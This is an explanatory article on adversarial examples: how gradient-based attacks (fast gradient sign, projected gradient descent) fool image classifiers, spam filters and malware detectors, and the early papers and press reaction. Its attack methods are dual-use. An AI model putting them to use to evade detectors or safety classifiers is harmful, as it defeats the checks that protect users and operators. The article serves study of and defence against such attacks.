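# Adversarial Examples and AI Safety: How a 2013 Finding About Image Classifiers Came to Matter for Alignment

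## What is an adversarial example, and how is one found?

An adversarial example is an input chosen, by search or calculation, to make a machine learning model err. The classic case is a photograph with a change too slight for a person to notice. For example, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in the MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, reproduce a picture of a pig that a network labels an airliner after a little noise is added. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, although people had been deliberately fooling simpler classifiers, such as spam filters, for years.

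Research on adversarial examples developed in computer vision and computer security. Researchers in AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, later connected adversarial examples to other failures, such as systems that score highly in ways their designers did not intend, or chatbots that give forbidden answers to cleverly worded requests. The underlying mathematics is fairly simple and starts with what an image classifier computes.

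### A classifier, its loss and its gradient

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns a label from a fixed list. The image is a row of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each point. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, has 32 × 32 points and three colours, so it consists of 3,072 numbers. The 224 × 224 pictures common in larger systems consist of 150,528. Below, x denotes this row of numbers and n its length.

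Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic, multiplying their inputs by adjustable numbers called weights and adding up the results. θ stands for all the weights. For each image, the network computes one score per label and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Its answer is the label with the highest probability.

The loss, L(θ, x, y), is a single number that measures how wrong the network's answer is when the correct label is y. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A probability of 99% gives a loss of 0.01, and 1% gives a loss of 4.6.

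The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, each showing how steeply the loss rises when one number increases slightly and the others stay fixed. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient in roughly the time it takes to run the network a few times, which makes training possible. The training program takes a batch of labelled images, computes the gradient with respect to the weights, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

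An attack uses the same machinery on the other argument of the function. Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss:

min over θ of L(θ, x, y), averaged over the training images.

An attack holds the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss:

max over η of L(θ, x + η, y).

Here η (eta) is the perturbation, a row of n small numbers to add to the image. The network itself doesn't change. Anyone who has the software to train a network has nearly everything needed to attack it. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and so lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

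### How large a change may be

Without a limit on how much the image can change, the attacker could simply replace the pig with a photograph of an airliner. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make, and a norm, which is the rule for measuring the size of a change.

The most common rule is the max norm, written ‖η‖∞, under which no number in the image may change by more than ε. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses the standard limit for CIFAR-10, which is 8/255 on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. The Euclidean norm, ‖η‖₂, is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few numbers or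 spread it thinly over all of them. A third rule, ‖η‖₀, counts how many numbers changed, which suits inputs made of yes-or-no features.

These rules are crude stand-ins for "a person would not notice". Rotating a picture by a few degrees changes nearly every number in it, so a rotated pig can be far outside the budget and still plainly be a pig. A malware author has no reason to keep changes small in any norm, because the altered program only has to keep working and get past the detector. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that small-norm budgets match real threats poorly. They argue for using them anyway because a network that fails under such a tight restriction will almost certainly fail under looser ones. A network that passes the test may still fail under looser restrictions.

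Definitions of an error also vary. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) distinguish three in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. The classifier may be said to err when it gives the altered image a different label from the one it gave the original, when its label is wrong for the altered image, or when its label is wrong for the original. These definitions nearly coincide for an accurate classifier and a tiny change. They diverge once the change allowed is large enough to turn a handwritten 3 into something a person would read as an 8, because the classifier may then be right to change its label.

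In the first search for adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label and looked for the smallest change to the image, in the Euclidean norm, that produced that label while keeping every pixel value within the valid range. This measures the distance to the nearest error. Most later work instead fixes ε first and checks whether there is an error within that distance.

### Average case and worst case

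Researchers usually test a classifier by measuring its accuracy on images it was not trained on, which shows its average-case performance. They measure worst-case performance with robust accuracy, the share of test images for which no change an adversary could make within the budget produces a wrong label. Salvatore and colleagues report that a conventionally trained network on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% at the 8/255 budget.

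The average and the worst case also differ in how hard they are to measure. A few hundred random samples give a decent estimate of an average. Finding the worst case requires a search, which can miss adversarial examples that exist, so robust accuracy measured this way is an upper limit on the true figure.

Random testing is a poor substitute for deliberately searching for failures. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, so the system will almost certainly look like one that never fails. Someone who searches for the failure on purpose may find it quickly. People therefore have a reason to attack their own systems even when they expect no enemy, because if a strong adversary cannot make a system fail, chance probably will not either.

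### White-box access, black-box access and transfer

An attacker with white-box access has the network's weights and structure and can compute the gradient directly, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls black-box attacks the most practical kind, since they need only the interface that ordinary users have.

Not having the gradient is only a modest obstacle for an attacker. If the system returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the scores change. If it returns only a label, the attacker can search along the boundary where the label changes. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

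Another method needs few or no queries to the target model. The attacker trains a substitute model for the same task, uses full access to it to make adversarial examples, and sends them to the target. This often works because an adversarial example made for one model tends to fool another, a property called transfer.

Researchers who test defences still prefer to assume white-box access. Carlini and colleagues borrow this reasoning from cryptography, where designers assume that the attacker knows everything about the system except a key that is easy to replace. A network that survives white-box attacks will also survive black-box attacks, but the reverse does not hold.

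### Why tiny changes add up

It is still puzzling that such small changes are enough. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation that uses only multiplication and addition.

Take the simplest possible classifier, one that decides whether or not a picture shows a panda. It has one weight for each input number and computes a score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

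or w·x + b for short, where b is a constant. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a probability of "panda", so a score of 0 means 50% and any positive score means "panda". Now add a perturbation η to the image. The score becomes

w·(x + η) + b = w·x + b + w·η,

and the attacker's whole effect is the last term, w·η.

Suppose the picture does not show a panda and the attacker wants the classifier to answer that it does. The budget allows a change of at most ε to each input. The best use of it is to raise the input by ε wherever the weight is positive and lower it by ε wherever the weight is negative:

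η = ε · sign(w).

Every product wᵢηᵢ then equals ε|wᵢ|. All of them are positive, so nothing cancels, and the score rises by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign.

Suppose an image has n = 10,000 inputs, the average weight has size m = 0.1, and ε = 0.01, one hundredth of the range from black to white. Changing one input by ε shifts the score by only about 0.001, but changing all 10,000 so that their effects add up shifts it by 10. An image that began with a score of −5, a 0.7% probability of "panda", would end with a score of +5, a probability of 99.3%. An ε of 0.005 would be enough to bring the probability to 50%.

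Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.01, about half the contributions to the score are positive and half are negative, so they mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.1, the typical total is εm√n, which is 0.1. The score might move from −5 to −4.9, and the probability stays at about 0.7%. The attack moves the score √n times as far as the noise does, here 100 times, and this ratio grows with the size of the input. With the same weights and the same limit of 0.01 per input, an attacker could move the score of a 784-point image by only 0.78.

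That last comparison assumes that m stays fixed as n grows. If training produced proportionally smaller weights for larger images, the shift would not grow. There is some evidence that image size matters in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked a variety of networks using the same photographs at a range of resolutions, and the distortion needed for a given success rate fell steadily as resolution rose. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional data or the way the networks are built. The linear argument is one of several explanations still under consideration.

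Real networks are not linear, but many of their units are made of straight-line pieces, partly because such networks are easier to train. For small enough changes to the input, a network therefore behaves roughly like the panda classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues also used this to explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. The direction of the perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches, and models that learn the same task tend to end up with similar weights, so a pattern of pluses and minuses that lines up with one model's weights will line up fairly well with another's.

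### From the formula to an attack, and to a defence

For a network with many layers there is no single w to read off. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image does the same job, since it gives the local slope for every input. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Here x is the original image, x′ the adversarial one, y the correct label, and ∇ₓL the gradient of the loss with respect to the n inputs, with the weights θ held fixed. The sign function keeps only whether each component of the gradient is positive or negative, and ε is the max-norm limit, the most that any single input may change. The attack takes one gradient computation. On the panda classifier it gives exactly the perturbation derived above.

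On a deep network, the one-step method is an approximation, because the gradient at x may change as the image moves. Projected gradient descent, the stronger standard attack, takes many short steps. After each step, it recomputes the gradient and brings any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back within that limit. By 2018, the MIT notes strongly advised against relying on the one-step method to attack or defend networks.

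The natural defence is adversarial training, which means training the network on inputs found by attacking it. Goodfellow and colleagues used a half-and-half mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on fast-gradient-sign images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the aim in a more general form:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + η, y) ].

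The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The inner part is the attack, which finds the perturbation η within the budget that makes the loss on image x with correct label y as large as possible. E is the expected value, the average over image–label pairs drawn from the data. The outer part is ordinary training, which looks for weights θ that make this average worst-case loss as small as possible. In practice, the training program attacks each image in a batch using the current weights, updates the weights on the attacked images with their correct labels, and repeats with another batch. Adding random noise to the training images instead would replace the inner maximum with an average, and most of that noise would cancel, by the same arithmetic as in the panda classifier.

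A network whose worst-case loss is close to zero on every image would, by definition, be safe from every perturbation within the budget. But nobody can compute the worst-case loss exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with the best attack available, and the protection may not extend to a better attack. Most defences published by 2019 failed, often quickly, when someone attacked them more carefully.

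## What did the papers of 2013 and 2014 find?

### Fooling spam filters and malware detectors

Spammers were getting past classifiers years before anyone published an attack on an image network. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described the contest as a game between a filter and an adversary. Their filter, a naive Bayes classifier, gives each word a number that reflects how much more common the word is in spam than in ordinary mail, and it rejects a message if the numbers add up to more than a threshold. A spammer who knows the numbers can work out the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total under the threshold. Dalvi and colleagues called the altered message the minimum cost camouflage. Szegedy and colleagues later posed almost the same problem for images.

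The test data were 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. In one version of the game, the simulated spammer could only add words, up to 20 per message. The filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages when they were unaltered and all 481 once the spammer had added words. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that assumed the spammer would use exactly this strategy and estimated how likely each incoming message was to be disguised spam. It missed 93 spam messages and rejected no legitimate mail. But the spammer was still playing against the old filter, so this result doesn't show how well the new filter would handle an adaptive attack. When both sides kept adjusting, neither reached a stable strategy. Words that counted as innocent in one round became suspicious in the next, the spammer dropped them, and they counted as innocent again.

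A naive Bayes filter is linear, meaning that each word raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount, as each pixel does in the panda classifier. Biggio and Roli report in *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, that security researchers knew before 2010 that linear classifiers were easy to evade. Some hoped that nonlinear ones would do better. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov seemed to confirm this in 2013, when their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files got only 0.025% of the files through. Biggio and Roli argue that the attack suited linear classifiers, so its failure was no evidence that a better-suited attack would fail too.

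Biggio's group, working with Šrndić and Laskov, then built a better-aimed attack. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) used projected gradient descent, which later became the standard attack on image networks, though with a different measure of distance. Each step followed the slope of the detector's score in the direction that made the input look more harmless.

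The detector in their main experiment counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a PDF file. The attacker could only add keywords, since deleting parts of a PDF tends to break it. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to fool a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. An attacker without access to the detector did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files, an early case of transfer. Small neural networks seemed much harder to fool because their score was almost flat far from the boundary, leaving the attacker no slope to follow. The attack became effective again when Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the malicious file towards known harmless ones.

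They also tried the method on pictures of handwritten digits. A linear classifier labelled an altered 3 as a 7, although the picture only weakly resembled a 7. But they were concerned with security throughout, and concluded that the results raised questions about whether such algorithms "can be reliably employed in security-sensitive applications".

### How Szegedy's paper came about

In an undated interview with Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data-labelling company Scale AI, the Google researcher Christian Szegedy said he had discovered adversarial examples in 2011 and set them aside for "more than a year, or almost two years". He and his manager had planned a paper called "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", but he was "too lazy" to write it. Then Wojciech Zaremba suggested combining the finding with other people's into a joint paper on various intriguing properties. Several contributors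 decided their own material wasn't interesting enough and dropped out, which left a paper mostly about adversarial examples. Szegedy said that if he had known this beforehand, he would have written it with Zaremba alone, or by himself, and called it "Adversarial Examples".

This recollection dates from years later, but some written evidence fits it. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow says his earliest record of Szegedy's work is a 2012 e-mail from the neural network researcher Yoshua Bengio. The 2013 paper presents adversarial examples in a section headed "Blind Spots in Neural Networks". Its experiments on AlexNet, a 2012 network, must have come after the original discovery.

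Biggio's paper appeared earlier in 2013 than Szegedy's, and Goodfellow, a co-author of Szegedy's, calls the two concurrent. He also says he coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write Szegedy's paper. Biggio and Roli object to histories that start the field in 2014. They have an obvious stake in the matter, but Goodfellow agrees with them on the dates.

Biggio's group wanted to know whether an attacker could evade a detector. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group wanted to see which features a network relies on, so they searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network classify one kind of object as another. They expected the search to alter the background or the object's shape, but the pictures looked the same as before.

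That surprise was new. Earlier attacks had fooled spam filters, malware detectors and small digit classifiers. Szegedy's fooled deep networks that had recently become very good at recognising photographs, with changes so slight that the right answer was not in doubt. According to Goodfellow, few researchers had cared about such errors before about 2013 because, for most tasks, "mistakes were the rule, not the exception".

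The earlier work was also not well known outside computer security. In November 2014 the statistician Cosma Shalizi presented Szegedy's paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University. He wrote in his slides, published as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, that "Someone should try this for a support vector machine", which Biggio's group had done the year before.

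### Single units and directions

The first of the two properties that the paper's title refers to concerns what individual units represent. Researchers had been interpreting networks by picking one unit, a single number computed inside the network, and looking for the images that made it largest. If all the images had, say, a round lower stroke, they took the unit to be a detector of such strokes. Szegedy and colleagues did the same with random mixtures of units. They chose a random direction v, computed v·φ(x), where φ(x) is the row of numbers that a layer produces for image x, and collected the images with the highest values. These images seemed to have as much in common as those for single units, both for digits and for photographs. Szegedy and colleagues inferred that the information lies in the whole space of a layer's activations and that individual units have no special status.

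The evidence is rows of pictures that are meant to look similar to the reader. Shalizi's *Notes* object that people are good at finding a common theme in almost any random collection of things. This objection weakens both the older claim about units and the criticism of it.

### The search and its results

For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues wanted to solve:

minimise ‖η‖₂ such that f(x + η) = l and every value of x + η lies between 0 and 1.

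Here f is the classifier. Nobody knows how to solve this exactly for a deep network, because the condition on the label is a yes-or-no matter with no slope to follow. They therefore replaced it with the loss for the wanted label, which does have a slope:

minimise c·|η| + L(θ, x + η, l), with every value of x + η again between 0 and 1.

The number c sets how heavily a large change is penalised. If c is very high, the best solution leaves the image almost unchanged, and the label stays correct. If c is low, the label flips, but the change may be larger than it needs to be. Their program tried different values of c to look for the smallest change that still produced the label l. For each value it used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that estimates the curvature of a function from successive gradients. This would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, meaning shaped like a single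 bowl. The loss of a neural network has many dips, so the method finds a small change but not necessarily the smallest.

They ran the search on three kinds of network. Several were small classifiers of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 images. Another was AlexNet, which sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. The largest, which they called QuocNet, had about a billion weights and was trained on some 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. They trained a simple classifier on top of it to tell cars from everything else. The search found an adversarial example for every image they tried on every network, and the changes to the images were small and hard to see.

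On AlexNet, they measured distortion as the root-mean-square change, which is the square root of the average squared change to each value. The average over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps. Changing every value in an image by 8/255, the standard limit for CIFAR-10, would produce nearly five times as much distortion. AlexNet classified every altered image that the paper shows for it as an ostrich, whatever the subject. They state that they picked the examples at random.

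The digits needed larger changes. Reducing accuracy on the training images to 0% took an average distortion of between 0.058 and 0.14, depending on the classifier. The classifier that needed 0.14 was also the least accurate, misclassifying a fifth of the unaltered digits. Szegedy and colleagues then compared the altered digits with digits under random noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, equal to the whole range from black to white and about 16 times the size of the adversarial distortion. A person can barely read the noisy digits, but 51% of them were still classified correctly. None of the adversarial digits were, though a person can read them easily. The errors therefore had to come from the pattern of the change, not its size.

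### Do the same images fool other networks?

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial images exploit quirks of a single network or also fool other networks. They made adversarial digits for each of six classifiers and gave them to the other five.

Three of the classifiers were linear and differed in the strength of their weight decay, a penalty during training that keeps the weights small. Two were neural networks with two hidden layers, of 100 or 200 units each. The last was built on an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. The table below gives the error rate, in percent, of each classifier (columns) on each set of images (rows). The row for unaltered images comes from a separate table in the paper.

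| Images | Average distortion | Linear, weak decay | Linear, medium decay | Linear, strong decay | Network, 100 units | Network, 200 units | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0 | 6.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Made for linear, weak decay | 0.062 | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Made for linear, medium decay | 0.1 | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 |
| Made for linear, strong decay | 0.14 | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 |
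| Made for network, 100 units | 0.058 | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 |
| Made for network, 200 units | 0.065 | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Made for autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 5 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Random noise | 0.3 | 15.6 | 11.3 | 22.7 | 5 | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The diagonal cells are all 100 by construction, because the search continued until each classifier got its own images wrong. The other cells give the error rates on images made for a different classifier. The network with 100 units got 20.3% of the images made for the network with 200 units wrong. It made no errors on the originals, even with larger random noise added, so some effect of the alterations carried over from one network to the other.

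Each figure needs to be compared with the top row, though. The linear classifier with strong decay got 21.1% of the digits made for the smaller network wrong, but it also got 21.2% of the unaltered digits wrong, so this result doesn't show transfer. Images made for that classifier fooled the two neural networks nearly half the time, but those images had more than twice the usual distortion. The size of the distortion can't be the whole explanation, since random noise of 0.3 produced errors of only 4 to 5% in the same two networks. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that other networks misclassify "a relatively large fraction" of adversarial examples. Their table supports this for some pairs of classifiers, but for others the effect is close to zero.

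All six classifiers had learned from the same digits, so the shared errors might have come from the shared data. To test this, the next experiment split the 60,000 training images in half. Networks A and B, which had different shapes, learned from one half, and network C, which had the same shape as A, learned from the other. Test digits altered to fool A raised C's error rate from 2.1% to only 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. Enlarging the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, in the same direction, raised C's error rate to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. B's error rate was 26.2% with the smaller changes and 98% with the larger ones. Shared training data made the errors carry over much more often, but they also carried over to a network that had seen none of the same images.

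This suggests that keeping a model secret gives little protection against attackers. Szegedy and colleagues instead drew a conclusion about learning. They reasoned that because adversarial examples are "somewhat universal", they aren't merely a result of fitting one training set too closely, and that training on them might help.

### Training on adversarial examples

They tried this on a digit network with two hidden layers of 100 units, mixing a pool of adversarial examples into the ordinary training data and constantly replacing some of them with new ones. The error rate on ordinary test digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. The gain over weight decay was about 40 of MNIST's 10,000 test images, and it appeared only when they generated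 adversarial examples for the inner layers as well as the image. They didn't report how often an attacker could still fool the retrained network. They were interested in adversarial examples as a source of better training data, and compared the idea to the existing practice of retraining a vision system on its hardest cases.

The search was too slow for large experiments. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the much faster fast gradient sign method. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it made a linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of the images. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear sums, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, a similar network got 87.15% wrong. A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white and is easily visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defended using it because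 the digits consist of ink or no ink, and people can still read them after the change. The changes were therefore "small" in a weaker sense than those in the AlexNet experiments.

Adversarial training with this method lowered the maxout network's error on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Enlarging the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer raised the error to 1.14% without adversarial training, but with it the larger network averaged 0.782% over five runs. This was the best published result for methods that ignore the arrangement of the pixels, although it was not statistically distinguishable from an earlier result of 0.79%.

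The effect on adversarial digits was much larger, with the error rate falling from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on images with random noise of the same maximum size, and these still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the adversarial digits, depending on the type of noise. When the adversarially trained network was wrong, it was still 81.4% confident on average. Some adversarial images also transferred between the old and new networks. The new network misclassified 19.6% of the images made for the old one, and the old network misclassified 40.9% of the images made for the new one.

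The 17.9% error rate was measured with the same one-step attack used in training, so a stronger attack could have produced a higher rate. This was not the main concern in 2014. The abstract presents adversarial training as a way to lower ordinary test error, and the introduction recommends it for a benefit beyond dropout's.

### Rare pockets or broad regions?

Neither set of experiments explains how a network can classify nearly every new image correctly and still have an error very close to each one. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that the errors might lie in "pockets" so rare that a test set almost never contains one, but scattered so densely that there is one near every image. In the same way, there is a rational number as close as you like to any point on a line. They said they did not have a deep understanding of how often such errors occur.

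They also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. The limits for the eight layers with weights range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is close to 800,000, so in principle a tiny change could grow enormously on its way through the network. Small limits would prove that no adversarial examples exist within a certain distance of an input, but limits this large don't show whether any exist. They suggested penalising large limits during training.

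Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, rejected the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. On their linear account, any large enough perturbation in roughly the right direction should cause an error, so the errors should fill broad regions. They moved an image of a 4 step by step along the gradient-sign direction, both forwards and backwards, and recorded the network's score for each digit. The scores changed almost linearly. The network gave the right answer only in a narrow stretch around the original image, and its answers stayed wrong beyond that. Szegedy's earlier experiment also suggested broad regions, since each network still misclassified 100% of its own adversarial examples when the perturbations were enlarged. If the errors sat in tiny pockets, one would expect the larger perturbations to push some of the images out the other side.

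Broad regions also make transfer easier to explain. Under the pocket theory, it is hard to see why two separately trained networks would have pockets in the same places or agree on the wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this agreement by giving images made for a maxout network to a linear classifier and to a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored point. Among the images that both models got wrong, the linear classifier chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network 54.3%. The linear account predicts this difference, but the 54.3% is harder to explain. They attributed it to the RBF network also behaving in a partly linear way. They claimed only that linearity explains a significant portion of the mistakes the models share.

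"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) ruled out two other explanations. The first was that networks are vulnerable because they are trained only to tell classes apart, without learning what real images look like. But a network trained to model the images themselves still got 97.5% of adversarial digits wrong. The second was that each network has its own quirks, which would cancel out in a group. But an average of twelve maxout networks still had an error rate of 91.1% on images designed to fool the whole group, and 87.9% on images designed to fool just one member.

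The RBF network was the exception. It got 55.4% of the adversarial digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. But RBF networks generalise poorly, and the deeper versions that Goodfellow and colleagues tried were hard to train. They suspected that the near-linear behaviour that makes networks easy to train also makes them easy to fool. The case against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small, scattered pockets is stronger than the case that linearity is their main cause.

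### Confident labels for meaningless images

Also in December 2014, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) described a search for pictures that a network would label with near certainty but that no person would recognise as anything. These pictures are adversarial examples in the broad sense, because the search produced them in order to make a model err. They do not fit the narrow sense of 2013, which requires a small change to an original image that leaves it recognisable but changes the network's label.

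The search imitated evolution. A program kept one image for each label, altered one of them at random, and showed the result to the network. If the network was more confident in any label for the new image than for that label's current image, the new image replaced it. This method needs only the network's outputs, not its gradient. Nguyen and colleagues built the images in two ways. In the direct version, the program started from random static and changed pixels one by one. In the indirect version, it evolved a small formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce stripes, symmetries and repeated shapes.

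Within 50 generations, every run of the direct version had produced static that a digit network labelled as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over its 1,000 labels was only 21.59%, although the program reached at least 99% for 45 of them. With patterned images, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs.

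Many of the patterned images contained some features of the object they were labeled as. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. The search only had to produce features that distinguish one label from the others, not the whole object. Patterns often repeated, and removing some of the copies usually lowered the network's confidence a little. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks respond more to small and medium-sized features than to overall structure. Some of the images also fooled a second network with 99.99% confidence, while others fooled only the network used to evolve them.

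Nguyen and colleagues tried to remedy this by repeatedly retraining the digit networks with an added label for "fooling image". Each new network learned to recognise the old fooling images, but the program then evolved new ones that fooled it.

Goodfellow and colleagues responded in an appendix to their paper. They thought the evolutionary search was unnecessary, at least outside ImageNet. They fed 10,000 images of random noise to a maxout digit network and counted an error whenever it gave any digit a probability above 50%. The error rate was 98.35%, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A linear classifier made the same error on 59.8% of the images and an RBF network on none. They attributed the errors to the same linearity problem: a linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data, so the network becomes very confident about inputs unlike those it was trained on.

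"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) reports that adding one gradient-sign step to random noise made a CIFAR-10 network assign a chosen label in 75.3% of attempts, averaged over the ten labels. Training could make a network reject pure noise every time without any loss of accuracy on real digits, but noise with a gradient-sign step added still fooled it.

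## How did machine learning researchers and the press receive the result?

Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper online in December 2013 and presented it the following April at the second International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). On 27 May 2014 it reached Slashdot, a news site where programmers submit and discuss stories. In the submission, *The Flaw Lurking In Every Deep Neural Net*, mikejuk (2014) called the blind spots astonishing and the transfer between networks "even more shocking", and asked what would happen if a self-driving car's network mistook a pedestrian for a clear road. The story drew 230 comments.

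### The argument on Slashdot

Many commenters replied that people make such mistakes too, citing optical illusions, faces on the Moon, and a paper bag that looks for a moment like a dog. One disagreed, arguing that people mishear in a noisy room or misjudge distances in a storm, but that in normal conditions nobody recognises one child and mistakes a similar-looking child for a washing machine.

Two commenters said that Google's self-driving cars didn't use neural networks. One of them had taken a course from Sebastian Thrun, a leader of the project, and understood that the cars avoided or stopped for anything their laser sensors detected. If they were right, the risk of a car misreading a pedestrian was still hypothetical in 2014, at least for Google.

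Others suggested that because a car's camera takes many pictures a second, if one frame fooled the network, the next would probably correct it. They also proposed adding a little random noise to an image several times and averaging the answers, or taking a vote among different kinds of classifier. These ideas would help if the errors were random, but an image that fools one classifier often fools others, which makes a vote less useful. In his 2015 article *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow reported that he had tried averaging over several models and over several glimpses of an image, without success.

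Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, pointed an object-recognition app on his phone at the wavy lines that Nguyen's network had classified as a starfish. The app also identified them as a starfish, even though it ran a different network and the lighting and angle were different. George described the test to David Berreby, who wrote a feature on the subject for the magazine Nautilus in 2015. The test is weak evidence about nearly invisible changes to photographs, because it used a single image that had some of a starfish's colours.

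Two commenters came closer to the technical point. One noted that the standard theory of learning from examples assumes that training and test data come from the same source. Someone who picks test inputs to cause errors breaks that assumption, so the theory does not guarantee protection against them. The other wrote that people who worked with neural networks had long suspected something of the kind, and that the result was "almost a relief". How much it mattered in practice would depend on the size and density of the blind spots. Goodfellow and colleagues published their evidence for broad regions of error seven months later.

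### What people thought was at stake

Some readers were drawn to the prospect of better accuracy. One Slashdot commenter thought the greatest thing about the research might be its new way of enlarging a training set. The first of several "myths" listed in Goodfellow's article is that adversarial examples don't matter because they don't occur in practice. His first answer is that training on them can lower the error rate on ordinary images.

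Security came up more often, usually as a list of places where a wrong answer would hurt someone. In June 2014 Ran Bi, a master's student, wrote *Does Deep Learning Have Deep Flaws?* for the data science news site KDnuggets. Szegedy had suggested that such inputs are extremely rare. Bi replied that they could still occur, and asked readers to imagine such blind spots in criminal detection, security devices or banking. In October the blogger Durusau (2014), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks [Gaming Neural Networks]* asked how people who use a ready-made network could check its answers. They presumably use one because nobody has time to look at every input.

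*On the Claim for the Existence of "Adversarial Examples"* (2014), by Neocleous and Schizas in Cyprus, called the claim premature. Szegedy and colleagues had not proved that every network has blind spots, and they had tested only feedforward networks, in which signals travel one way, whereas brains are full of feedback. Neocleous and Schizas added that some people see through an illusion that fools most others, so some network might classify adversarial examples correctly. They also imagined the harm that errors could do, such as a false diagnosis of cancer, an army bombing the wrong building, or a prisoner whose execution depends on an IQ that a network has misjudged. They feared that the finding might hold back neural networks, as Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's criticism had in the 1960s.

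The last argument is mistaken, because a classifier can resist adversarial examples made for another classifier and still have its own. Szegedy's digit classifiers resisted many of the images made for one another, but each was fooled by all the images made for it. The point about feedback was reasonable in 2014.

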